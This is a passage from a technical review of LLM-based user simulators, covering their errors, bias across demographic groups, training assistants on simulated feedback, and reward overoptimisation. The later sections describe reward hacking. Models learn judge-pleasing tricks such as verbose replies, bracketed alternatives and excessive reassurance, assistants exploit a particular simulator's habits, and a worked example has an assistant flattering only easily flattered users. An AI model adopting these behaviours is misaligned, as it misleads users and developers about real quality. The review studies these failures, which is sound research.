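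Real people show the opposite pattern. In the film data, more active users gave lower average ratings (rank correlation −0.37), though the correlation was much weaker for CDs (−0.07). These figures compare different people, so they cannot show what would happen if one person became more active, but they do not support the simulator's sudden rise in ratings. Kim and colleagues attribute the rise to the model accepting films it would otherwise reject in order to follow the instruction to keep browsing.

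Their remedy uses the user's past sessions to calculate how often items from the user's five favourite categories usually appear, then labels each new page as above, near or below that level. The simulator must judge the page by this label before it considers activity, and it must leave after two poor pages in a row. This reduced the excessive browsing and inflated satisfaction.

The remedy had a smaller effect on training. Kim and colleagues fine-tuned a film recommender on simulated choices from Agent4Rec users. The share of real held-out choices in its top five rose from 39.2% without the remedy to 40.8% with it for users with low activity, and from 40.1% to 40.6% for highly active users. The paper does not report the recommender's performance before fine-tuning, so we cannot tell from these figures whether the simulated feedback improved it.

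A stored preference can also influence answers where it doesn't apply. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. An assistant that remembers the preference may suggest fast tracks. In the paper's test, a model reads a request and a stored preference and decides whether the preference should be ignored, play some part in the answer, or determine it. When the preference should have been ignored, people were correct 86% of the time, DeepSeek-V3 38%, GPT-4.1 28%, GPT-5 12% and the small Qwen2.5-7B 6%, even though the prompt told each model to judge whether the preference applied.

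When several preferences were stored, people made every decision correctly for 73% of requests, while the models did so for 2% to 6%. Feng and colleagues suggest that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences. The evidence is mixed, because the three larger models follow that order but the smallest model did worst of all. Feng and colleagues trace the error to a tendency to reuse words already in the prompt. When someone asked for a gift for a cat, words such as "lively" and "reunion" in the stored preferences made similar words more probable in the answer.

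These tests used assistants, but a personalised simulator also works from a stored profile. If the profile includes a traveller's preference for breakfast, the simulator could mark down a good answer about flight times because it doesn't mention breakfast. Training on that feedback would teach the assistant to bring up breakfast even when it is irrelevant.

Feng and colleagues' remedy has the model work out, for each possible way of using the preferences, what request the user would have written if they had meant that. For example, someone who wanted a party gift for a cat would probably have mentioned the party. In a test with several preferences per request, the share of correct decisions rose from 40% to 52%, and the share of requests with every decision correct rose from 1% to 24%. The remedy did better on failures that Feng and colleagues collected from a commercial assistant, resolving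 about 80% of them.

### Too little variety

Simulated users resemble one another more than real people do. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, 2026) measured this for 24 simulators, using 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. For each real conversation, they gave every simulator the user's goal and let it hold its own conversation with an assistant. A language model then described how the user behaved in every conversation, including how they made requests and reacted to answers. The researchers clustered these descriptions into 500 groups of similar behaviour.

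This gives two distributions over the groups, P for real users and Q for simulated ones. Mehri and colleagues compare them with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½·Σ P(c)·log(P(c)/M(c)) + ½·Σ Q(c)·log(Q(c)/M(c))

Here c is a group and M is the average of P and Q. The divergence is 0 if real and simulated users fall into the groups in the same proportions, and it grows when simulators miss common behaviours or overproduce rare ones. As a baseline, two sets of real users with similar goals had a divergence of 0.028 for coding and 0.020 for writing. The lowest divergence for any simulator was 0.246 for coding, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 0.411 for writing, from UserLM, the model fine-tuned on real chats. UserLM had an unfair advantage because its training data overlapped with the test data.

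Gemini 3.1 Pro missed users who were terse and gave blunt orders, and it invented enthusiasm, thanks and frequent greetings. The lack of variety is therefore partly a result of the same cooperative bias. Assistant training may contribute to this. In a preliminary experiment on writing, a small Qwen model was closer to real users before that training than after it.

Simulator rankings depend heavily on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro did poorly on Zhou and colleagues' index. HumanLM-opinion, a simulator trained to imitate people, came last on that index but was nearly the best on coding here. Customer-service tasks require a simulator to follow detailed instructions, which may lower the scores of models that are otherwise good at sounding like people. So a developer can't assume that a simulator chosen from one published ranking will suit another product.

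Mehri and colleagues tried to restore some variety by choosing at random between two simulators for each conversation. Combining Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 reduced the divergence for coding from 0.246 to 0.226, closing only about 9% of the gap between the best single simulator and real users. Pairing two similar simulators did worse than using the better one alone. This is to be expected from Zerhoudi's result, since mixing models can't supply behaviour that they all lack.

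When simulated users lack variety, the simulators of two different people may give nearly the same feedback. A blunt traveller and a chatty one may react differently to a long reply, but if both simulators are friendly and patient, the assistant will receive the same approval from each.

### Uneven accuracy across groups

All these errors affect some people more than others. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya et al., 2026) compared simulated and real customers on 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the assistant. The participants came from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The Americans were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). For each group, the researchers calculated the calibration error, which is the gap between the assistant's success rates with real and simulated customers, averaged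 over six levels of difficulty.

The assistant completed 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of AAVE. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. The gap in task completion was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% versus 33.4%), although only 22 of them were AAVE speakers. The table compares only people aged 18 to 34 because all participants from the other countries were in that age range.

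| Participants aged 18 to 34 | Tasks completed | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 17.6 |
| India | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| US, AAVE | 41.0% | 18.9 |

The difference in success between the two American dialects was statistically significant, but the differences between countries were not. The calibration errors are less certain because Seshadri and colleagues set the difficulty levels from only five simulated runs per task. Some of the error is therefore chance, although it affects every group.

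The simulated customers had no dialect, age or nationality, so every group's results were compared with the same simulated success rates. The calibration error therefore measures how far one generic simulated customer was from each group, and it was smallest for White Americans who speak Standard American English. A personalised simulator could in principle do better by reading each person's own messages, but Seshadri and colleagues did not test one. Results also depended on which model played the customer. On the full set of retail tasks, the same assistant completed 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That difference is about as large as many of the improvements developers hope to measure.

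Simulators can also be less accurate for people who are unusual in ways other than dialect. Chen's simulator was wrong mainly about customers who did not buy, and PersonaJudge was less accurate for people who often disagreed with the majority. Errors about such people would also be the hardest to notice in an average. Suppose a simulator predicts which of two replies a person prefers, and is right 70% of the time for 900 users and 50% of the time for another 100. Its overall accuracy is 68%, but for the 100 it is no better than chance. An assistant trained on its predictions for all 1,000 would improve for the majority, but the changes for the other 100 would be unrelated to what they want. If the errors for the 100 were also mostly in one direction, as they are for customers who want to leave, training would make the assistant steadily worse for them while the simulated scores went up.

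## Training on simulated feedback

Simulated feedback can change only the current answer, or it can change the model that writes all later answers.

### Within a session and between sessions

Dai and colleagues call the first kind of change online adaptation. After a correction, the search engine they propose reruns the later stages or rewrites only the parts of the answer that the correction affects. If the simulator narrows the hotel question to quiet hotels, the engine finds new pages and writes a new answer. But its models stay the same, so it will probably make the same mistake when the traveller asks a similar question next month.

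The second kind, the offline update, happens between sessions. Search companies commonly retrain their ranking models every day, starting from the previous day's version and adding the newest logs. Dai and colleagues propose extending this to every stage of an AI search, using corrections from both users and simulators.

| Stage | What training encourages | What training discourages |
|---|---|---|
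| Splitting the question | The revised sub-queries | The original sub-queries |
| Retrieving and ranking | Documents that users marked relevant or clicked, or that the answer cited | Documents that users marked down or filtered out |
| Writing the answer | Passages that users accepted or barely changed | Passages that users corrected or flagged as invented |

Some of these positive examples are weak evidence of what the user wanted. The engine chooses which passages to cite, so training on its citations can reinforce a bad retrieval. A passage may also be unchanged because nobody checked it. If the simulator fails to notice the wrong dates in the SIGIR draft, the log will record them as a good example.

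### Learning from pairs of answers

A before-and-after edit gives a pair of a preferred version and a rejected one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which UserMirrorer used to train a simulator, can also train a search engine or assistant on such pairs, without a separate reward model. Training lowers a number called the loss, which for one pair is:

L = −log σ( β · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

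Here x is the request, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the rejected one. π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to request x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, which stays fixed. Each inner logarithm measures how much more or less probable an answer has become since training began. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The positive setting β controls how close the model stays to its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

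Suppose the assistant can give only two replies, one recommending the near hotel and one the cheaper hotel, and the starting model gives each with probability 0.5. On one past trip the traveller could have booked either hotel and chose the near one, so y⁺ is the reply recommending it. Before the update, π and π₀ are equal, so both inner logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log(0.5), or about 0.693.

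Let d be log( π(near) / π(cheaper) ), which starts at 0. With β = 1, the loss is −log σ(d), and its slope at d = 0 is −0.5, so a training step increases d. A step size of 1, far larger than a real one, raises d to 0.5. The probability of recommending the near hotel then rises to 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.474.

A trip on which the traveller took the cheaper hotel pushes the model the other way. If β is 1, the pushes from the 35 near and 15 cheaper bookings balance when the model recommends the near hotel 70% of the time. If β is 0.1, they balance only when it does so more than 99.9% of the time. The developer's choice of β can therefore determine whether the same bookings produce an assistant that sometimes offers the cheaper hotel or one that almost never does.

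Simulated pairs can remove the balance. If the simulator always returns its most likely answer, it will choose the near hotel in all 50 pairs. No pair then favours the alternative, so the loss keeps falling as the probability of the near hotel approaches 100%, whatever the value of β.

### Learning from scores

DPO works from stored pairs, whereas reinforcement learning uses scores for new answers that the model writes during training. The usual objective, which training tries to raise, is:

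J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

r(x, y) is the reward for answer y, such as the simulator's approval, and E[ ] is its average over the requests and the model's own answers. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The sum runs over all possible answers, and the result is then averaged over requests. The divergence is 0 when the two models are identical and grows as they separate. β sets how much reward the model must gain to justify a given amount of change.

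Suppose the simulator gives the near hotel a reward of 0.7 and the cheaper one 0.3. The starting model recommends each half the time, so its average reward is 0.5, its divergence is 0, and J is 0.5. With β = 1, J is highest when the model recommends the near hotel 60% of the time. The average reward is then 0.54, the divergence is 0.02, and J is 0.52. With β = 0.1, J is highest when the model recommends the near hotel 98% of the time, and with no penalty, 100% of the time.

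The penalty measures how far the assistant has moved from the starting model, not how well it matches the traveller's preferences, so it limits a correct simulator's influence as much as a wrong one's.

### A recommender and a simulated user in a loop

A recommender can also respond to simulated feedback without any change to its model. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Agentic Feedback Loop Modeling Improves Recommendation and User Simulation*, connected two GPT-4o mini agents. The recommender agent reads a person's history and a suggestion from a conventional recommender, then proposes one item from a list of 20 and gives a reason. The user agent reads the same history, the proposal, and a score from a statistical model trained on real choices. It then decides whether the item is the best on the list for this person.

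If the user agent accepts, the loop ends. Otherwise, it explains its objection, and both agents store the item and the two explanations in memory. The recommender agent then tries again, for up to four rounds. In one example, the recommender agent proposed the musician Charlie Clouser to a listener who liked upbeat, experimental music. The user agent rejected him and named three artists it preferred, including Rusko. The recommender agent then proposed Rusko, and the user agent accepted.

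In relative terms, the loop did 11.52% better on average than the recommender agent alone at finding the item the person chose next, and 21.12% better than the user agent alone at recognising which items a person had really chosen. When the conventional recommender was SASRec, a widely used model of what people choose next, the share of correct proposals rose from 32.0% to 37.7% on music data, from 39.0% to 41.0% on games, and from 41.1% to 43.2% on films. The test sets were small, so these gains amount to about seven, four and two more correct proposals respectively.

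Much of the accuracy came from the statistical models, which were trained on real choices. Without them, the loop's accuracy on films fell from 43.2% to 21.1%. All three datasets were offline records, so no real person reacted to a proposal.

Cai and colleagues also tested for popularity bias and position bias on the music data. Recommenders tend to favour popular items, but from the second round onwards the loop proposed more of the less popular artists. Moving the correct artist to the start or end of the list gave no consistent advantage. These results are encouraging for a loop of four rounds, but they are weak evidence about systems that retrain on their own results, because only the agents' memories changed. Cai and colleagues leave training the agents on this feedback to future work.

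*RecoWorld* (Liu, Lin et al., 2025) describes how such training might work. In this design from Meta, a simulated user goes through a list of recommendations one at a time. For each item, the simulator reasons about it, takes an action such as clicking, skipping or watching for 20 seconds, and updates a description of the user's state of mind. Before leaving, the simulated user can give an instruction such as "more interesting content", and the recommender produces a new list. The session ends when the simulated user leaves without giving an instruction.

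The reward is based on the whole session, for example time spent or number of clicks, and the long-term goal is to keep users coming back. The recommender could learn from these rewards through reinforcement learning or DPO. The paper contains no experiments, only a short illustration in which GPT-4.1 plays a man who likes deep-sea fishing and martial arts.

This reward depends heavily on when the simulated user loses interest, and the simulated customers in Chen's sales study were too receptive. Session time is also a doubtful measure of satisfaction, since a session would count as a failure if the user quickly found a good video and closed the app.

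### Critiques that change the recommender's code

*Self-EvolveRec* (Kim, Park et al., 2026) uses simulated feedback to redesign the recommender. A simulator plays a sample of users, each with a real history and the three traits used in Agent4Rec, and writes a critique of each user's recommendations. For example, it might write that the recommended electronics are too expensive for a user who wants cheap accessories. A language model then summarises the complaints that many users share. A diagnostic program also checks for faults that no user would see, such as different items having nearly identical numerical representations.

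A planning model turns these reports into search queries, finds research papers on the problem, and writes a development plan. GPT-5 then edits the recommender's code. The new version is trained on real interactions and scored on real choices held out from training, and the cycle repeats. The system can also change the diagnostic program, for example by writing a new test to measure variety if simulated users complain about a lack of it.

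The final test measured how often the recommender ranked a person's real next choice among the top five of 100 items. Starting from SASRec, a version of the method guided only by accuracy scores did this for 48.7% of users on music CDs and 34.3% on electronics. Adding simulated critiques raised these figures to 51.0% and 35.5%, and the full method reached 52.7% and 35.9%. The diagnostic program in its original, fixed form helped much less, and it slightly lowered the result on CDs.

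The simulator behind these gains was not especially good at predicting individuals. When picking a person's next choice out of 20 items, it was right 34.7% of the time on CDs and 22.4% on electronics, compared with 28.8% and 21.9% for a basic recommender. Its critiques could still help because the system pooled them across users, used them for ideas, and scored the resulting code on real choices. VerRec similarly used written reviews to guide a recommender's next attempt.

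Kim and colleagues also report higher satisfaction among simulated users from two other systems, Agent4Rec and PUB. This evidence is weaker because those simulators may share the first one's errors.

### Testing the trained assistant on people

Real choices recorded in the past cannot show how people would respond to a newly trained assistant. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this directly. They trained the same small assistant, Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters, against four simulators and kept everything else the same. All four simulators came from one model with 14 billion parameters:

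- The first was the standard role-played user, a general model with instructions to act as a person with a given goal.
- The second opened each conversation with a real user's first message and role-played the rest.
- The third also started from a real message, and its prompt gave it a randomly chosen manner, such as impatience or careless typing.
- The fourth was fine-tuned on the users' side of about 269,000 real chats with ChatGPT, much like UserLM.

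None of the simulators represented a named individual or had a person's history. They only played the user and did not score the assistant. After each conversation of up to five exchanges, two separate language models read it along with the user's goal and scored the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10. The reward was the average of the two scores.

Training used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The assistant held five conversations from each starting point, and training raised the probability of its replies in the conversations that scored above the group's average. The objective included a KL penalty with a β of 0.001. With the third simulator, the simulated user had the same manner in all five conversations, because otherwise the assistant could have scored badly just because the user was impatient. Each training run used about 100,000 simulated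 conversations.

Suh and colleagues then recruited 283 people to work on a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Each person chose a topic and wrote to two assistants at once for at least five turns, without knowing which was which. At every turn they picked the better reply, explained why, and continued from it. The study compared three assistants: one untrained, one trained with the standard role-played user, and one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Ties counted as half a win.

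| Comparison | Win rate of the first assistant | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with role-played user vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs trained with role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training against the role-played user therefore produced no detectable benefit for people, even though it raised the assistant's reward. Training against the fine-tuned simulator helped, though people still preferred the untrained assistant about four times in ten. Participants often described the better assistant as more personal and natural, but some found its responses too long when they wanted something brief. The intervals cover variation among participants' choices, but not how much the result would change if the researchers repeated the training.

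### Personas, larger simulators and unfamiliar users

Suh and colleagues tested more variations with WildBench, a set of 1,024 real requests, each with a checklist of what a good answer should contain. Three language models not used in training judged by majority vote which items an answer met. The untrained assistant met 51.1% of them. Training with the role-played user raised this to 53.6%. Starting from a real first message raised it to 56.6%, and adding the random manners raised it to 57.7%. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator reached 61.5%.

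The random manners are a simple form of persona conditioning, and they contributed little by themselves. The assistant trained with them won 51.0% of direct comparisons with the one trained without them, which is within the margin of error. The manners cover how a user types and reacts but not the person's tastes, so this result does not show whether a detailed individual profile would help.

A larger role-playing model did not help significantly either. Replacing the 14-billion-parameter model with a newer 32-billion-parameter one raised the checklist score only from 57.7% to 59.2%. With fine-tuned simulators, the score rose from 60.7% at 7 billion parameters to 61.5% at 14 billion and 64.8% at 32 billion, and the last increase was clear. Suh and colleagues suggest that a larger role-playing model writes more fluently but no more like a real user, while a larger model trained on real chats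 can learn their patterns better.

Another test paired each assistant with every simulator, including ones it had not trained with. The table gives average scores, converted to a scale of 0 to 100, from the same two judge models that supplied the training reward. The last row shows results for a fifth simulator, which was not used to train any assistant and was fine-tuned on separate chats with other versions of ChatGPT.

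| Simulator in the test | Untrained | Trained with role-played user | Trained with real first message | Trained with random manners | Trained with fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-played user | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| With real first message | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| With random manners | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
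| Fine-tuned on other chats | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

Scores can be compared only within a row, because some simulated users are easier to please than others. In the top row, the assistants trained with the standard role-played user and with the fine-tuned simulator score 88.5 and 88.7, but in the bottom row they are almost ten points apart. A developer who tested an assistant only with the simulator it had trained against would have missed the difference that people noticed.

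Testing with unfamiliar simulators is therefore a useful check, but it still overstated the benefit. In the last two rows, the assistant trained with the role-played user scored about 12 points above the untrained one, yet participants had no preference between them. The writing tasks in the human study may explain part of this discrepancy. Another likely reason is that the assistant had learned what these judges reward.

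Suh and colleagues also trained an assistant without a simulator, to write the next reply in real, recorded conversations, using the same judges and reward. On WildBench, it met 61.0% of the checklist items and had a 49.3% win rate against the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator, so the two were practically equal. The simulator-trained assistant scored 0.9 to 2.2 points higher in simulated conversations, perhaps because it had practised whole conversations instead of single replies. The study did not compare the two assistants in tests with human participants.

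### Letting the simulator set the reward

Suh's experiment shows that a simulator's realism matters when it plays the user, but separate judges decided what counted as good. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) uses one model for both jobs. Before writing the user's next message, the simulator privately assesses the assistant's last reply with a short thought, a rating from 1 to 5, and a note of whether the user would praise or criticise it. The rating can then serve as the reward.

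Real chat logs rarely contain ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred users' likely opinions from about 136,000 conversations. The simulators therefore learned about satisfaction partly from another model's guesses. To test them, Naous and colleagues used 909 conversations in which real people had rated an assistant's help with maths or writing. The trained simulators' ratings had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with the human ratings, compared with 0.24 to 0.34 for simulators that only had a prompt. Training improved the correlation, but most of the variation in people's ratings remains unexplained.

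They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO. Before training, it met 28.8% of WildBench's checklist items. After training, it met 41.1% when the reward came from a separate judge scoring its replies to the simulated user, and 41.4% when the reward was the simulator's own ratings. The difference is smaller than the variation between repeated tests, so the two rewards worked about equally well. Using the simulator's ratings cut the computing needed by more than half, because training did not have to run a separate judge.

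Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the ratings the simulator learned from and also decided whether the final answers met the checklist. Its preferences could have affected both, so this result is not evidence that the simulator judges as users do. Naous and colleagues did not test the trained assistants with people, and their simulator, like Suh's, represents users in general.

*Personalized Deep Research Query Refinement with Graph-Scaffolded Evidence Grounding* (2026) comes closer to a personalised simulator. It trains an agent to ask questions that clarify a research request. A simulator answers them using facts about one persona from a benchmark. If those facts don't support an answer, the simulator gives a brief, non-committal reply instead of inventing a preference.

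The reward comes from a formula that gives credit for identifying the needs on a target list and subtracts points for wrong guesses, repetition and asking several questions at once. The simulator's approval is not part of the formula, so an overly friendly simulator cannot raise the score by being pleased. However, the formula requires a list of the person's needs, which a benchmark can supply but a developer serving the real traveller would not have.

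## Reward hacking against a simulated user

Reward hacking happens when a system raises the score it trains on without serving the person better, and sometimes while serving them worse. This requires no intent to cheat, because training makes highly scored answers more probable, and some answers score highly only because of errors in the simulator.

### Why selection favours error

A simulator's score for an answer has two parts:

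U = V + X

V is the person's real satisfaction with the answer, and X is the simulator's error, which is positive when the simulator overrates the answer. Suppose V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. This simulator has no overall bias, because it underrates answers as often as it overrates them. Suppose also that an assistant drafts 100 replies to the traveller and sends the one with the highest score.

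The simulator's score U has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the winning reply's score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. The traveller's real satisfaction V and the simulator's error X vary equally, so each accounts for half of that score on average. V is therefore about 1.8 for the winning reply, whereas a perfect simulator would have picked a reply worth 2.5 on average. Although the simulator is unbiased across all 100 replies, it tends to overrate the winner because an overrated reply is more likely to win.

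| Replies drafted | Average score of the winner | Traveller's real satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

In this example, the traveller always gains from more drafts, but the score increasingly overstates the gain. Reinforcement learning applies a similar pressure, since it also samples several answers per prompt and favours the highest-scoring. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that sampling more answers per prompt made reward hacking start sooner in coding tasks.

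The outcome is worse when the errors are negatively correlated with satisfaction. Suppose the simulator overrates long, reassuring replies that the traveller finds tiresome, so that X tends to be high where V is low. If X has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.6 with V, the highest-scoring of 100 replies scores 4.0 on average. The traveller's average satisfaction with it is −0.3, which is lower than for a reply chosen at random. Simulated users' systematic errors, such as excessive friendliness, could produce this pattern.

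### Rare, large errors

Extreme errors are almost impossible under a normal distribution. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied what happens when they are rare but more likely than that in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and light-tailed otherwise.

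To see the effect of rare, large errors, suppose one reply in 100 contains something that mistakenly adds 20 points to its score. A set of 100 drafts has a 63% chance of including at least one such reply, which will almost always win, however ordinary it is. The winning score then averages about 14, and the traveller's real satisfaction falls from 1.8 to about 0.8. If the error is truly heavy-tailed, the largest mistake keeps growing as more drafts are generated. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the error is independent of satisfaction and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the score required of an answer eventually leaves the person no better off than with an average answer.

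The KL penalty, which discourages the system from moving far from its starting model, doesn't reliably prevent reward hacking. Suppose the starting model exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t². Training could raise the chance of answers scoring above 1,000 from one in a million to one in 100. This adds about 20 points to the average score with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Raising the chance of answers scoring above a million from one in a trillion to one in 100,000 also adds about 20 points, with a divergence of about 0.00015. If scores were normally distributed, the first change would require a divergence of about 5,000.

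Light-tailed errors are much safer. Kwa and colleagues proved that if such errors are independent of satisfaction, and satisfaction has no upper limit, weakening the penalty lets real satisfaction grow without limit. They then found that two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, gave roughly normal scores to text written by a language model. They also searched for strings of text that the larger model would greatly overrate. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have produced a divergence of about 13 while raising the average score by less than 0.03.

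This is only partly reassuring, because neither reward model simulated a particular user, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are probably not independent of satisfaction. Many simulators return a rating from 1 to 5 or a probability of approval, so their scores are bounded, but training will still favour a bad answer that wrongly gets 5 out of 5.

### Overoptimisation curves

The standard measurements of this effect come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They replaced people with a fixed "gold" reward model, whose scores counted as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimised answers against a proxy, and tracked both scores. The gold score at first rose with the proxy score, then levelled off and fell while the proxy score kept rising. Two formulas describe the gain in the gold score:

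Best of n answers: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, α sets how quickly the real score improves at first, and β sets how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain from picking the best of n answers would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and disappear when d reaches 5. Both α and β changed smoothly with the size of the proxy model, so the researchers could predict the real score. Larger trained systems gained less from the optimisation but had about the same gap between the proxy and real scores.

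Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added the amount of preference data. Their upper limit on the real gain is:

Gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given request, and σ is how much real satisfaction varies between answers. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so further optimisation doesn't help once K exceeds the logarithm. In a test of the formula, a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied up to 300,000 comparisons for training proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The predicted square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance.

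If p is 1, 50 comparisons support a gain of at most 3.0σ, and a K above 4.6 adds nothing. For 300,000 comparisons, the limits are 5.2σ and 13.3. A developer should therefore optimise much less against a model of the traveller's 50 bookings than against one trained on pooled data. These numbers are only a rough guide, because a personalised simulator also draws on what its language model learned from other people. The formula also assumes that the comparisons reflect real preferences, whereas a simulator's errors can be systematic. Both studies used a model in place of people, and neither dealt with individual tastes.

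### What a judge overrates

When a simulator acts as a judge, the system trained on its scores can learn to produce whatever the judge overrates. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write the next line of everyday conversations between two people. A judge model of the same size compared each line with what the person had said and gave it up to 2 points, based on how similar the meaning was and how much of the information it included.

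The judge's scores rose throughout training, to about 1.4 for a model that answered directly and about 1.8 for one that reasoned first, but both models got worse at predicting real replies. The average log-probability they gave those replies, which would be 0 for perfect prediction, fell from −3.56 to −4.4 and −10.2 respectively. Two annotators compared 100 generated lines from each model with the real ones, without knowing which was which. The untrained model had a win rate of 36.5%, and neither judge-trained model won a single comparison. Fine-tuning on real replies instead gave 47.25%.

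The judge-trained models learned to write very long replies, repeat recent lines word for word, restate details, and ask needless questions. They sometimes put several alternative replies in brackets, presumably because one of them might match. They also used too much reassurance and politeness. Filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks, but the models learned others.

The researchers had checked the judge before training. On the two criteria they used, its scores correlated at over 0.5 with those of Claude Opus 4.5, which correlated at over 0.5 with human ratings. The judge also saw the real reply every time, which a simulator judging a new answer would not. As with the search labels that Clarke and Dietz studied, the earlier check gave little protection once a system was optimising for the judge's scores.

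All of these tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, although Gandhi and colleagues give no figures. They did not train against Opus 4.5 because of the cost, so their result shows only that tricks developed against a weaker judge work less well on a stronger one. A model trained against the stronger judge might find different tricks.

A small, specialised classifier used as the judge can fail even faster. *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter simulator with rewards for conveying its whole task and for sounding like a real user. The naturalness reward came from a 395-million-parameter classifier trained to tell real users' messages from simulated ones. When the classifier was kept fixed, the simulator reached the maximum naturalness reward within 75 steps by writing much longer messages in fewer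 turns.

Gul and colleagues then tested the trained simulators with three detectors of simulated text, and counted a conversation as natural if at least one detector classified it as human. The simulator trained against a fixed classifier passed in only 11.3% of conversations, compared with 42.0% for one trained with no naturalness reward. Simulators trained with a language model as the naturalness judge passed in 14.0% or 24.5%, depending on the scoring method.

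Retraining the classifier every 25 steps raised the pass rate to 71.8% but did not remove every artificial pattern. A new detector trained specifically on that simulator gave its conversations an average 9.4% probability of being real, down from 25.3% before reinforcement learning.

### Learning one simulated user's habits

A reliable check of the result doesn't remove the problem if a simulator still plays the user. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained assistants to carry out customer-service tasks such as changing a booking. A program compared the final state of the database with the correct one, so the assistant could not earn the reward for completing a task by sounding convincing.

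In one experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. The assistant trained with the more predictable customer, at a temperature of 0.1, earned more reward, and earned it sooner, than the one trained at 1.0. The researchers then tested both assistants on τ²-Bench, a successor to the customer-service test τ-bench, with GPT-4.1 as the customer. The first assistant's score rose, peaked after about 600 to 700 training steps on the retail tasks, and then fell sharply. The second assistant's score held steady or improved, and eventually overtook the first's. The decline did not appear when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer in the test.

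Zeng and colleagues call this user-simulator hacking. They suggest that the assistant learned to phrase questions in ways that drew extra hints from that particular model, though they did not show which phrases did so. The reward was accurate in one sense, since the assistant did complete the tasks. But it had become good at completing them with one kind of customer, which is closer to overfitting than to fooling a judge. Suh and colleagues' assistants also did worse with simulated users they had not trained with.

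Zeng and colleagues' evidence comes from one comparison, shown as curves, in which language models, including GPT-4.1, simulated all the customers. The comparison shows that the assistant depended on the simulator it was trained with, but not how it would have performed with people. Personalisation could strengthen this dependence. A simulator of one traveller has a narrower range of moods and phrasing than a simulator of everyone, so an assistant might learn to handle only the simulated version of that traveller.

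### Behaving badly only towards some users

A system that treats all users alike can learn only tricks that work on average, but one that can tell users apart can also learn tricks that work on a few people and use them only on those people.

Suppose 2% of an assistant's users are easy to flatter. Flattery raises their approval rate from 50% to 90%, but lowers everyone else's from 70% to 30%. Flattering everyone would cut the overall approval rate from 69.6% to 31.2%, so training would discourage it. Flattering only the 2% would raise the overall rate to 70.4%. Training would favour this, but the improvement is so small that a developer might not notice it.

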